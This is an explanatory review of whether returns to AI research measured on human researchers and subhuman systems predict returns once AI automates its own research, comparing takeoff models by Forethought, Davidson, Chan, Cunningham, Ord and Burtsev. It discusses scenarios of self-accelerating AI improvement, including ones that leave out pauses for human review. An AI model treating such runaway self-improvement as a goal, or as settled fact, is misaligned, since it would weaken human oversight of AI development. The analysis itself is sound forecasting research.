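# Whether returns to AI research measured below human level predict the returns above it

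## What the difficulty exponent is and what it would have to predict

The returns to AI research are how much a given amount of research improves AI methods. Economists have estimated such returns for many fields and usually find that progress takes more research over time. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed far more research labour to keep up the same pace. Unlike crop research, AI research makes a product that can do the research, which matters a great deal for forecasts. Laboratories already hand most of their coding, and a growing part of their experimental work, to AI systems.

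The question is whether each improvement comes faster or slower than the last when an improved AI does the improving. Better AI adds research effort, which speeds up progress, but the easy improvements also run out. The statistician I. J. Good, who introduced the idea of an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, thought one would unquestionably follow once a machine could design better machines. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reply that it may not follow if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough.

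Forecasters use an exponent to represent how fast AI research gets harder. They estimate it from human researchers improving mostly subhuman systems, from differences among people, or from today's partly automated laboratories. It is not known whether any of these estimates will still hold once AI surpasses people, and many forecasts depend on whether they do.

### The research law

Most of these forecasts start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technology in a whole economy. For AI software the equation is

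dA/dt = E^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is software efficiency, the inverse of the computing power that a model takes to reach a fixed level of performance. Cunningham and colleagues report that better methods cut the training time for matching GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. By that measure, A rose 700-fold. The term dA/dt is the speed at which A rises. E is research effort, the total researchers' labour, AI labour and experimental computing power that go into finding better methods.

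The parallelisation exponent, λ, determines how much faster progress goes when effort rises at a given moment. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace. Economists usually put λ lower because people working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work, which economists call the stepping-on-toes effect (Ord 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*). If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort makes progress only about 52% faster.

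The difficulty exponent, β, represents what economists call fishing out, in which researchers find the best ideas first. Dividing both sides of the equation by A makes the exponent's role easier to see, because the left side becomes a growth rate, the proportional gain per year.

growth rate of A = E^λ · A^(−β)

If β is 0, constant effort yields constant proportional growth. With β at 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 29% unless effort rises, and with β at 0.8 the cut is 43%. If β is negative, each improvement makes the next one easier.

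A field can offset rising difficulty by adding effort, and the returns to research, r = λ/β, measure how much growth in software efficiency, A, it gets for a given growth in effort. Suppose that research effort doubles every year and that A has settled into steady growth. A then doubles r times a year, which means once a year if r is 1 and once every two years if r is 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues derive this rule by setting the change in the growth rate to zero. It lets researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of A by the growth rate of effort. But a steady trend fixes only the ratio of λ to β, not their separate values. The pair λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 gives the same steady history as the pair λ = 1.2 and β = 1.0, and their predictions differ only when effort stops growing at its old rate.

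### Closing the loop

Now let AI systems do all the research, on a stock of computing power that stays the same. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* sets out the simplest version. If AI software becomes twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so effort is proportional to A. Write E = kA, where k stands for the chips, and substitute:

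growth rate of A = k^λ · A^(λ−β)

Everything now depends on the sign of λ − β. If λ is larger than β, which is the same as saying that r is above 1, growth speeds up as A rises, with no extra people and no extra chips. This is self-sustaining acceleration. If r is below 1, growth slows down, and if r is exactly 1 it stays constant. (Ord uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β. The threshold falls at 1 there too, but the numbers on either side of it are not comparable.)

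If λ = 0.6, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.6 because it doubles the AI workforce, and by 2^(−β) because it makes further gains harder.

| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, r | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| Effect of the doubled workforce | × 1.52 | × 1.52 |
| Effect of harder problems | × 0.71 | × 0.57 |
| Net change in growth rate per doubling of A | up 7% | down 13% |
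| Growth rate after ten doublings | twice the starting rate | a quarter of the starting rate |

With β at 0.5, growth accelerates slowly, reaching ten times its starting rate only after 33 doublings, by which time A has risen ten-billion-fold. With β at 0.8, A keeps rising without limit, but more and more slowly.

Chan and colleagues average published estimates to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which give a much steeper curve. Jones's model, as Ord presents it, keeps λ at or below 1; a higher value means that extra researchers help one another more than they get in one another's way. With these values, the growth rate rises 31% with each doubling of A. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress reaches ten times its starting rate after about 8.5 doublings, or 17 months.

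The 700-fold gain on GPT-2 is about 9.5 doublings over seven years, and people did nearly all of the work. For the 17-month forecast to be right, λ and β must hold through almost as many further doublings, with AI doing the work and getting better at it throughout. Chan and colleagues say explicitly that the result depends on r staying at its estimated level and on no other bottleneck appearing.

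A small change in the exponents can also spoil a forecast. If λ stays at 0.6, a rise in β from 0.5 to just over 0.6 turns acceleration into slowdown. If β stayed at 0.5 for ten doublings and then jumped to 0.8, the growth rate would double over those ten and return to its starting value after five more.

The threshold also doesn't determine how fast progress would be. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of them. The leading companies now employ thousands. At λ = 0.6, a thousandfold jump in effort would make progress 63 times faster if nothing else limited it. If r were 0.75, progress would then slow, but A would have to double about thirty times before progress returned to its old speed. So progress could be very fast for a decade even with r below 1, and a burst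 of speed is poor evidence that r is above 1. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches the same conclusion from a different model, in which more computing power or more researchers can speed up progress without making the loop self-amplifying.

"If nothing else got in the way" is a large assumption. Epoch AI cautions that experiments probably drive much of the progress in software, and that better software may not make those experiments much cheaper. In that case, research effort would grow more slowly than A, and the equation would overstate the feedback. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this point mixed.

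### Two crossings of human level

Human level means the performance of the best human experts on a stated task, and AI passes it at different times on different tasks. The equation has no term for human level. Burtsev's loop becomes self-amplifying when the gain from using AI in research outweighs the growing difficulty of research at the frontier. That can happen at any level of capability, so there is no reason for r to pass through 1 just as AI passes human level. Human level matters here because the data run out near it.

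"Passing human level" can describe two events that are easily confused. The system crossing happens when the AI that researchers are improving becomes better at its task than the best people. The researcher crossing happens when the AI doing the improving becomes better at research than the best people. Stockfish, an open-source chess program, reached the system crossing long ago, and human developers kept improving it. An automated laboratory could reach the researcher crossing while the models it trains are still worse than people at handling physical objects. Forecasts of self-accelerating AI usually require both crossings, with superhuman AI researchers improving superhuman systems.

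Past data come almost entirely from before either crossing. Epoch AI measured research effort in computer vision by counting the distinct authors who published in the field. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, likewise uses the number of human researchers as a proxy for effort. Most of the AI systems these researchers improved were worse than experts at most things.

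The difficulty exponent could change at the system crossing, because a superhuman system has fewer examples to learn from. Chan and colleagues note that people may struggle to produce useful demonstrations for such a system, but that models can sometimes learn without them, as in mathematics and coding, where they generate their own attempts and get a fast check on whether each one worked. The exponent could also change at the researcher crossing, because how hard an improvement is to find depends partly on who is looking. A more capable researcher may easily find improvements in a field that humans have already searched thoroughly.

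The parallelisation exponent bears more on the researcher crossing, because its measured values describe how much human researchers duplicate each other's work. Millions of copies of one AI model might all think of the same experiment at once, or they might coordinate far better than people do. Chan and colleagues doubt that the economic models apply at that scale, since some problems have to be solved in sequence and economists have only checked the equations against growth of a few per cent a year.

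The conversion of A into research effort is probably the least understood part of the loop. E = kA gives the loop its cleanest mathematics, and it is exact when every gain in software goes into running more copies at lower cost. But more copies of a human-level researcher never make the researcher crossing, the event that matters most for extrapolation, because each copy stays at human level. For this reason, Ord describes the model as one of an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, and says that an actual intelligence explosion remains to be modelled.

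When gains go into abler systems instead, Chan and colleagues assume that effort still rises in proportion to A, an assumption they call "potentially questionable". They note that even a vast number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius, in which case effort would rise faster than A. If effort instead rises as A^φ, where φ = 1 is the proportional case, the growth rate goes as A^(φλ−β), and acceleration requires φ times r to exceed 1. A forecaster who knew r exactly could therefore still get the direction wrong. At φ = 0.8, the example with β = 0.5 changes from acceleration to a slight slowdown. At φ = 1.5, the example with β = 0.8 speeds up by 7% per doubling.

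Cunningham and colleagues in effect split φ into two steps, from software efficiency to AI capability and from capability to research effort. The first step could weaken at the system crossing if there is a limit to how capable models can get. The second depends on what they call the returns to intelligence, which they think nobody understands well. These returns have not been constant so far. Cunningham and colleagues judge that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

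Hardly anyone expects the exponents to stay constant forever. Chan and colleagues hold that r must eventually fall below 1 because AI progress will run into computational and physical limits, though they do not know how far off those limits are. Ord objects to the choice of a power law itself, and shows that other equally simple equations can produce a quite different kind of faster-than-exponential growth. Cunningham and colleagues derive their conditions without assuming constant exponents, and allow that acceleration might be short-lived. Researchers still disagree about whether the exponents change near human level, and in which direction.

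The smooth view is that the difficulty of research does not change in any special way at human level, so exponents from past research are the best available guide to the stretch just beyond it. The harder view is that β rises past the measured range or the conversion into research effort weakens, so progress slows sooner than the estimates imply. Two other views hold that researchers abler than any person would work very differently from people. On one, this makes improvement easier, and past estimates understate the acceleration. On the other, the difficulty of improvement can't be known from present data, and past estimates have no bearing on it.

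## The view that the difficulty curve continues smoothly

The most detailed forecasts that rely on extrapolation are the researcher Tom Davidson's, which concern takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly matching people to far surpassing them. Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, assumes that AI capabilities improve continuously with research effort. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), which Davidson co-wrote, simulates what happens once AI does all AI research on a fixed stock of chips. It extrapolates from the effort that past doublings of software efficiency took, and lists "assuming AI progress follows smooth trends" among its limitations.

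Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had already made a more general case in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, "we will probably have a slightly worse AI", because a slightly worse version of something is easier to work out. By the same reasoning, AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it.

### No marker for human level

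Developers pretrain a language model by having it predict text word by word and adjusting it to reduce its average error. That error doesn't depend on how well a person would have predicted the same text. Likewise, in later training on tasks with checkable answers, the model gets credit for a right answer whether or not any person could have found it. If the difficulty curve bends exactly at human level, something other than the training objective must be the cause.

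Results under these objectives have been fairly regular so far. Forethought's earlier paper notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from experiments that used less than a thousandth of its computing power. The paper also argues that there is no good reason to expect a limit just above human level, since humans are presumably the first species on Earth clever enough to do science, not the cleverest possible.

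This argument covers only the scoring rule. People wrote the training data, so human level could still matter there. A smooth score also doesn't guarantee smooth gains in ability. Forethought assumes that each doubling of effective compute (physical computing power multiplied by software efficiency) will keep improving capabilities as much as it has in recent years, and calls this "arguably an aggressive assumption".

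Human evolution is a difficult case for this view. According to Davidson's summary of the 2023 report *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, human brains have only about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, yet only humans do science. Human level was not a special point for evolution, but something still changed abruptly. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes Christiano's answer, which is that evolution was never selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so simple changes that would have made them much better at both could go unused for a long time. AI developers select for usefulness directly, so they should find such changes early and in small steps.

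That is a good reason to expect fewer sudden jumps in AI than in evolution. But the argument still allows for small design changes that sometimes greatly increase general ability, and nobody knows whether AI developers have already found all of them.

### Trends that have held

Forethought reports Epoch AI's estimate that the training efficiency of language models doubled about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, a total gain of more than 60,000-fold over about sixteen doublings. The true doubling time could be anywhere from five to fourteen months. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reports no convincing argument that a large discontinuity is more likely in AI than in technologies generally, for which the base rate is extremely low, but it calls the question open.

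That base rate is weaker evidence about the difficulty exponent than it seems. AI Impacts counts a discontinuity when an advance pushes some measure of progress well above its past trend. If β rose from 0.5 to 0.8, software efficiency would keep rising from the same point, only more slowly, and a slowdown never counts as a discontinuity under this definition. So a history with few discontinuities could still include many changes in the rate of progress.

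Long exponential trends aren't universal in software. Forethought cites an analysis of how algorithms in general improved on very large problems over several decades. Close to half of the classes of algorithm had almost no improvement, and only about a quarter doubled their efficiency in under a year on average.

A straight trend line also depends on inputs that grew throughout the period it covers. Forethought notes that researchers may have been finding easy improvements at each new scale of hardware, and that these would run out if the stock of chips stopped growing. Progress would then get harder for a reason unrelated to human level.

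Forecasting from trends has missed at least once. In 2021 Christiano at first gave less than a 4% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, by the end of 2025. In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced a model that had reached it by solving five of the six problems. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the result showed little new capability, because the five problems were no harder than ones that AI could already solve. If so, capability advanced in small steps even though the forecast missed the date. Christiano had warned that such young trend lines could not be extended that far ahead.

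### Extrapolating a short way

Forecasts of larger gains require the curve to hold further. Forethought gives about a 60% chance that automated research would compress more than three years of AI progress, at the recent pace, into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Effective compute has lately grown about tenfold a year, so three years of progress is a factor of a thousand, or ten doublings of software efficiency, and ten years is 33 doublings.

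Forethought takes its starting estimate from Epoch AI's computer vision data, which cover about thirteen doublings. The three-year forecast is a fairly ordinary extrapolation because it assumes the curve holds for fewer doublings than that. The ten-year forecast is not an ordinary extrapolation, since it assumes the curve holds for two and a half times as many doublings as the data cover.

The stretch begins when AI takes over the research, which is some time after the exponent was measured. Forethought allows for this by lowering its estimate of r for the progress it expects before 2030. An exponent measured close to the handover would be a much better guide than one from the 2010s.

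Readers of *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, a forum post from January 2026, argued about where such extrapolation stops working. The post concedes that "current progress rates don't tell us much" about how hard it will be to find more advanced ideas that nobody has looked for yet. One commenter went further, arguing that a takeoff driven by software alone may depend on some mental resource that AI can increase but people hardly can, perhaps the ability to reach good designs from far fewer experiments or to build up theory that would take people a thousand years. Human research would then be no guide, just as nobody could have learned how quickly COVID-19 would spread by studying the years before it existed.

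The reply distinguished late takeoff from early takeoff. Late in takeoff, AI research may look so different from human research that human returns are very little evidence about AI returns. Early on, AI may resemble a very large human workforce, especially while people still manage it, so human returns are informative. If human returns are too low for early progress to compound, a takeoff from software alone becomes less likely overall, because it would have trouble getting started.

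The commenter didn't accept this. If AI at one level of ability fails to set off a takeoff, that shows only that this level wasn't enough, and the next one might be.

The distinction between early and late takeoff seems right, and it means that high and low measurements of r aren't equally informative. A high r is a reason to expect acceleration in early takeoff, which would also bring late takeoff closer. A low r is a reason to expect delay, during which laboratories would install more chips, but it can't rule out that more capable systems would later do what the first ones couldn't.

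Nobody in the exchange estimated how many doublings the early stretch covers. It most naturally ends at the researcher crossing, when AI becomes better at research than the best people. Forethought's simulation starts before that point, with AI that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast.

### The smooth prior

If there is no more reason to think β rises past human level than to think it falls, the best single guess is that it stays the same. This is the usual defence of extrapolating beyond the available evidence, and it's reasonable within limits.

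Davidson's 2023 report shows that allowing for a break in the difficulty curve should widen a forecast in both directions without moving its median much. The report's simulation estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. The median was 2.9 years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of more than 12.5. Davidson then adjusted these figures using his own judgment, chiefly to account for discontinuities that the model ignores and for delays in training and deploying AI. The median became 3 years, and the range widened to between 0.3 and 20.

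However, symmetric uncertainty about β doesn't produce a symmetric growth forecast. If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the growth rate doubles over ten doublings of A. If β is instead equally likely to shift to 0.3 or 0.7, the growth rate either rises eightfold over the same stretch or halves. The average of these two outcomes is more than four times the starting rate, although the average β is still 0.5. A single forecast based on the middle value therefore understates both the expected growth rate and the chance of a slowdown.

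The prior also matters only while the reasons on each side are about equally good. One well-supported mechanism that makes research harder or easier would outweigh it.

### Smooth and constant

A curve can be smooth even if its exponent changes. In Forethought's simulation, r falls by a fixed amount with each doubling of software efficiency, until it reaches zero at the most efficient software possible. Forethought puts that ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first AI that can automate research. To get this range, it assumes that training such an AI takes about 10,000 times as much computation as a human lifetime of learning, then adds an estimate of how far machines could improve on human learning, for instance with more and better data. Forethought says that this estimate involves a fair amount of guesswork.

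The effect is large. Forethought's median case starts with r at 1.2 and the ceiling 11 orders of magnitude (about 37 doublings) away. It uses an effective λ of 0.3, because it attributes only half of software progress to labour and holds the computing power behind the other half fixed. With those values, its equations give the following growth rates, as multiples of the starting rate.

| Doublings of A | Growth rate if r stays at 1.2 | Value of r if it declines | Growth rate if r declines |
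|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 12 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 24 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Neither path has a break. A laboratory could hardly tell them apart after six doublings, but after 24 they differ by more than a factor of ten. Acceleration would end after about three doublings if the ceiling were at 6 orders of magnitude, and after about nine if it were at 16.

Forethought says its rule for the decline could be too aggressive or too conservative. There is some precedent in hardware for returns changing over time. Forethought's earlier paper cites Davidson's estimates that each doubling of cumulative research spending has historically halved the cost of computing power about seven times, but only about five times for AI chips between 2006 and 2022. Both figures may be too high.

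The smooth view implies neither endless acceleration nor a slow takeoff. Davidson's summary gives about a 15% chance that AI would go from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating all of them in under a year, even if progress is continuous with no kinks.

### What could be special about human level

There are three main candidates, and the smooth view can absorb any of them if its effect arrives gradually.

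Human text and human feedback are the most obvious training inputs that become less useful above human level. Human examples stop at the best human performance on each task, and a rater who can't follow either of two answers gives the model little useful information by choosing between them.

AI would run out of human examples to imitate at different times on different tasks, so across AI research as a whole the loss would look like a slow rise in β. Forethought also expects AI to assemble better training data than people have, including demonstrations of performance well above human level. The curve would break only if much of past progress came from imitating people, those examples ran out on most research tasks at about the same point, and nothing replaced them.

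People also check answers, which is easier in AI research than in most fields because a laboratory can run a new training method and measure how much computing power it saves, without judging the idea by eye. Mathematical proofs are harder to score. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, a forum post carrying OpenAI's July 2025 announcement, describes the Olympiad answers as multi-page proofs that are hard to verify, and says that progress on them meant going beyond clear-cut, verifiable rewards. This is some evidence that training can work when answers are hard to check, although human experts could still grade those proofs.

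If checking results only takes more effort, the difficulty curve bends gradually. But if laboratories reach an area where they can't tell an improvement from a mistake, even by measurement, progress there could stop quite abruptly.

Human review can also limit the pace. Forethought's scenario excludes pauses for people to understand new developments or make sure that they are safe. If people instead kept a tenth of the work and did it at the old speed, progress could never become more than ten times faster, however many AI researchers a laboratory ran. To an outside observer, this would look like a collapse in returns, even though β had not changed. Christiano expects no sudden speedup when such limits end, because by the time people leave a process altogether, they will be adding only modestly to its output.

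The handover of research to AI is the third candidate, and it would change the pace much more than the exponent. Forethought's 30 copies, each working at 30 times human speed, amount to 900 times as much labour. Forethought estimates that software progress would speed up by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8, while the exponents stay the same. A chart of progress over time would show a sharp break, but the underlying difficulty curve could be unchanged.

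AI will probably also take over AI research in stages. Davidson guesses in his summary that by the time AI can automate 20% of cognitive work in the economy, it will have automated 20% to 40% of the cognitive work in AI research and sped that research up by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8. Forethought's broad conclusion held when it simulated a gradual build-up.

AI systems that are better at research than any person are harder to place on a smooth curve. To keep them on it, Forethought counts a gain in ability as one doubling of software if it speeds up research as much as doubling the number of copies would. But the conversion rate comes from small machine-learning experiments and from productivity differences among people, all inside the range that people have observed. Nobody has measured how many copies of a researcher inside that range would match one beyond it. Forethought also says that its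 model doesn't cover superhuman AI opening up qualitatively new forms of progress.

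## The view that improvement gets harder past the measured range

Any β above zero means that good ideas get harder to find as research progresses, and the smooth view accepts this. The view discussed here is that the difficulty will rise faster than past research implies, so an exponent measured on human researchers and subhuman systems gives too optimistic a forecast of returns above human level.

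Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves made an early version of this case in 2011, in reply to the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil held that technological returns grow exponentially and expected superhuman AI to bring about a "singularity" by 2045. Allen and Greaves argued that science has a "complexity brake". The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them as writing that understanding the brain is "getting harder as we learn more", because every closer look turns up more variation among neurons.

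AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* describes how Allen based a forecast on the complexity brake. He argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that the software could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating a brain, or from building something equivalent from scratch. He thought that understanding the brain well enough by 2045 would take a massive acceleration of science, and that the brake made this unlikely.

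Developers have since built language models without waiting for neuroscience, so the growing difficulty of brain research hardly affected them. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a newsletter post from 2025, applies the same idea to AI itself. GPT-4 answered every query from a single set of weights, while later versions of ChatGPT also need search, code execution and memory. The post predicts that each change will matter less as developers add more components. Neither version of the argument includes an estimate of how much harder progress becomes, so a forecaster can't weigh this effect against a feedback loop.

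### Falling research productivity

The philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) gives figures on how much harder progress has become in other fields as the easier discoveries are used up. In the 1950s, drug companies won approval for more than forty drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research. By the 2000s, they won approval for fewer than one. Developed countries raised agricultural research spending by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad also cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and co-authors, who found in 2020 that semiconductor research had become eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014. The industry kept up Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity every two years, only by spending far more on research.

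Progress can accelerate even as research productivity falls. Over 43 years of Moore's law, chip capacity doubled about 21 times while research effort rose eighteen-fold, or just over four doublings. That makes r, the number of capacity doublings per doubling of research effort, about 5. If chips could design chips, and twice the capacity meant twice the design effort, progress would accelerate strongly even though each doubling of capacity made research about 13% less productive.

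Crops look quite different. By 1991 each research dollar bought only about half as much yield growth as in 1971. If yields were growing by around 2% a year, they rose by about half over those twenty years, which puts r at roughly 0.6. (The drug figures don't convert into r, because they count approvals and give no level of quality to set against the cost.)

So a sceptic has to show that AI software is more like crops than chips, or will become so. Thorstad considers whether AI researchers might escape the pattern and mostly rejects the idea, because fishing-out is "a feature of problems, not agents". Any sensible search finds the easiest discoveries early, whoever is searching. AI would cope better with another cause of falling productivity, the growing stock of knowledge that researchers have to master.

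This argument supports extrapolation as much as it undermines it. If the difficulty comes from the problem itself, a β measured on human researchers already includes it and should be the same for AI researchers, because the argument gives no reason for β to rise.

Thorstad's point about distance better supports the view that improvement gets harder. Falling productivity may do little harm to research that goes slightly beyond current knowledge, but it compounds over many orders of magnitude, and rapid growth often slows before it gets that far. A 1960 model extrapolated the accelerating growth of the world's population to infinity in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations projected in 2019 that population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. The 1960 curve, however well it fitted past growth, gave no sign that families would start having fewer children. A steeper rise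 in the difficulty of AI research would also need a cause of that kind.

### Limits on software efficiency

Software efficiency has a ceiling, since no program could match a top expert while running on a pocket calculator. Forethought estimates that 6 to 16 orders of magnitude separate the first AI able to automate AI research from that ceiling. The first 2 to 6 would bring AI to the efficiency of human learning, and the other 4 to 10 lie between human learning and the best learning possible.

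Forethought reaches its estimate of 4 to 10 orders of magnitude by multiplying guesses about separate gains. A brain has around 100 trillion synapses but takes in only about a billion pieces of data in thirty years, and correcting that imbalance might improve efficiency by a factor of 10 to 100,000. More relevant and better-presented material might add a factor of 10 to 3,000. Removing the brain's physical constraints, such as slow signals between distant regions, might add a factor of 3 to 100. Smaller factors come from the best of human genetic variation, better learning rules and copies that share their internal states directly. The product ranges from 4 to about 14 orders of magnitude, and Forethought lowers the upper end to 10 because some of the gains may overlap.

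Progress toward a fixed limit slows long before reaching it. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel (low-level code that does a chip's basic calculations) that runs at 50% efficiency, so its efficiency can at most double. Suppose each round of engineering removes half the remaining waste. Efficiency rises from 50% to 75%, then to 87.5%, then to just under 94%. The gains are 50%, 17% and 7%, although the engineers do equally good work each time.

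Burtsev models the same effect for AI capability as a whole. Frontier hardness is how quickly research loses productivity as capability rises. In Burtsev's reference case, it is 2 at the start, 4 halfway to the limit and 10 at 80% of the way. For illustration, Burtsev places artificial general intelligence at the halfway point and superintelligence at 80%. The loop amplifies itself only while the feedback from better AI is stronger than the hardness. With a constant feedback strength of 3, self-amplification would therefore stop a third of the way along, before general intelligence. With a strength of 5, it would stop at 60%, and it would last until superintelligence only with a strength above 10.

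If r falls by equal steps, as Forethought assumes, acceleration stops after a fraction 1 − 1/r₀ of the distance to the ceiling, where r₀ is the starting value of r. That is a sixth of the way if r starts at 1.2, and nearly three quarters if it starts at 3.6, the top of Forethought's range. But returns could fall sharply far from the ceiling if further gains need experiments too large to run, or they could stay high until only one order of magnitude remains.

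A forecaster who expects acceleration can reply that the ceiling is too far away to matter soon, and that it can move. Burtsev's limit applies to a single research paradigm, and a major scientific advance could push it out. The argument from distance is the weaker of the two, since Forethought concedes that the gains it allows for would be much bigger than any in the historical record. The 700-fold gain on GPT-2 is less than three orders of magnitude.

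The distance also depends on the laboratory's goal. Forethought's range describes how much more capable a system could become on a fixed amount of training computation. Forethought thinks there may be much less room to reach the same capability with less computation, because nobody could train a human-level system on the computation that GPT-4 uses for a single step of its output. The research law defines software efficiency as this second kind of gain. A laboratory that tracked only the computation needed to match an old model could therefore measure a collapse in returns while its newest models were still improving quickly.

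A ceiling on learning efficiency makes improvement harder gradually, with no particular change at human level. The exception would be if evolution had already made human learning nearly as efficient as possible, since the ceiling would then be just above human level. That seems unlikely. Forethought points out that evolution is a blind search that leaves clumsy designs in place, such as a nerve in the giraffe that runs down the neck and back up, ending near where it began.

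### AI that helps with only part of the work

Training a model involves many processes, and AI will probably be better at improving some than others. Cunningham and colleagues represent this with two processes whose computing costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

AI improves only A₂, the efficiency of one process, while A₁ stays constant. Suppose training uses 100 units of computation, and 90 of them go to the process that AI can improve.

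| Doublings of A₂ | Cost of the improving process | Cost of the other process | Overall efficiency, A | Gain in A from the latest doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 1.0 | – |
| 1 | 45 | 10 | 1.8 | 82% |
| 2 | 22.5 | 10 | 3.1 | 69% |
| 4 | 5.6 | 10 | 6.4 | 36% |
| 6 | 1.4 | 10 | 8.8 | 12% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 9.9 | 1% |

A can never rise above 10, however fast A₂ improves. The laboratory might still reasonably think that an explosion has begun, because it has tripled its overall efficiency after two doublings. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a "growth spurt". Thorstad makes the same point about algorithms with parts that can't be sped up.

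This could make past exponents too favourable even if they were measured perfectly. Human researchers could work on whichever process was holding them back, so past exponents reflect how efficiency grows when effort goes wherever it's most useful. AI researchers that can't work on some of the processes would make less progress, and a forecaster who applied the human exponent to them would expect the early pace to last longer than it would.

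Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking an idea takes few resources, such as in making models run faster, and least with new architectures, where it takes many. They also report an early sign of a spurt, in which AI agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model found cheap gains at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. Returns to human labour held up much better.

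After a spurt in one process, a laboratory would move its people and AI systems to the process that lags, because work there becomes much more valuable. In the example, doubling A₁ at the start would raise overall efficiency by only 5%, but after six doublings of A₂, the same improvement would raise it by 78%. Moving people and AI systems helps, but if only people can do the work on A₁, progress falls back to roughly the pace at which they improve it.

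The slowdown is gradual and happens because AI is below human level on some of the work. It ends when AI reaches human level on the lagging process too. If this mechanism mattered most, a forecaster should expect progress to slow before AI has surpassed people in every part of AI research and to speed up again afterwards.

### Methods that need more computing power

Forecasters usually assume that better methods and more computing power are interchangeable, so that doubling either has the same effect on capability. This is true only if new methods help equally at every scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and co-authors which found that they help more at the frontier. Pretraining efficiency grew by a factor of about 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 a year at the frontier. Over seven years, that compounds to a 17-fold gain at small scale and a 610-fold gain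 at the frontier.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals computing power multiplied by software efficiency, but only up to the point where efficiency matches computing power. Beyond that point, better methods add nothing unless computing power also grows. For example, a laboratory with 100 units of each has a capability of 10,000. If its AI researchers raise efficiency to 1,000 on the same chips, capability stays at 10,000. If the laboratory then raises its computing power to 1,000, capability rises to a million. Anyone who had watched efficiency and computing power rise together would have credited the methods with gains that also required more chips.

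Forethought lowers the estimate of r from about 3 to 1.2 in two steps. It first corrects for efficiency gains that only appear at larger scale. Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition has efficiency doubling every nine months, while OpenAI's estimate for ImageNet, which leaves out those gains by keeping performance fixed, has it doubling every 16 months. Forethought therefore multiplies r by 9/16, which gives 1.7. It then subtracts 0.5 for progress towards the ceiling by 2030.

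The two growth rates in the Gundlach study imply a larger reduction, to 0.44 of the original value. Replacing 9/16 with this figure in Forethought's calculation gives an r of about 0.9, so progress would slow from the start. The comparison is rough because a laboratory that stopped buying chips would remain at frontier scale, not at the small scale where methods improved slowly.

Cunningham and colleagues themselves give the best reply, which is that researchers may have found methods that suit large scale because their laboratories were scaling up. They had little reason to look for methods that get more out of a fixed stock of chips. If chips became scarce, they would look for those instead, as academic groups with small budgets already do. Economists call this directed technical change. The 700-fold gain on GPT-2 supports the reply, since it works out at about 2.5 times a year, as fast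 as the frontier rate, for a model that is tiny by current standards. But some of that gain may be specific to one old target, and nobody has yet run a large research programme with fixed computing power.

This mechanism takes hold when computing power stops keeping up with methods, whether or not AI has reached human level. Full automation could still trigger it abruptly. If AI researchers suddenly improved methods several times faster while the stock of chips grew at its usual pace, efficiency would outgrow the computing power needed to use it. Progress would then stall soon after automation, and an outside observer could easily mistake this for a limit on what superhuman researchers can do.

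### Human examples and human checks

Of the mechanisms sceptics propose, only the loss of human examples and checks gives a reason to expect improvement to get harder from human level, and specifically from the system crossing.

How much this difficulty matters depends on how much past progress came from human data, and researchers disagree about that. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who argued in 2025 that most algorithmic progress is progress in data, including better filtering of text and expensive material for the later stages of training. They also cite Anson Ho and co-authors, who concluded in 2024 that most new methods get more out of existing data, so data need not run short.

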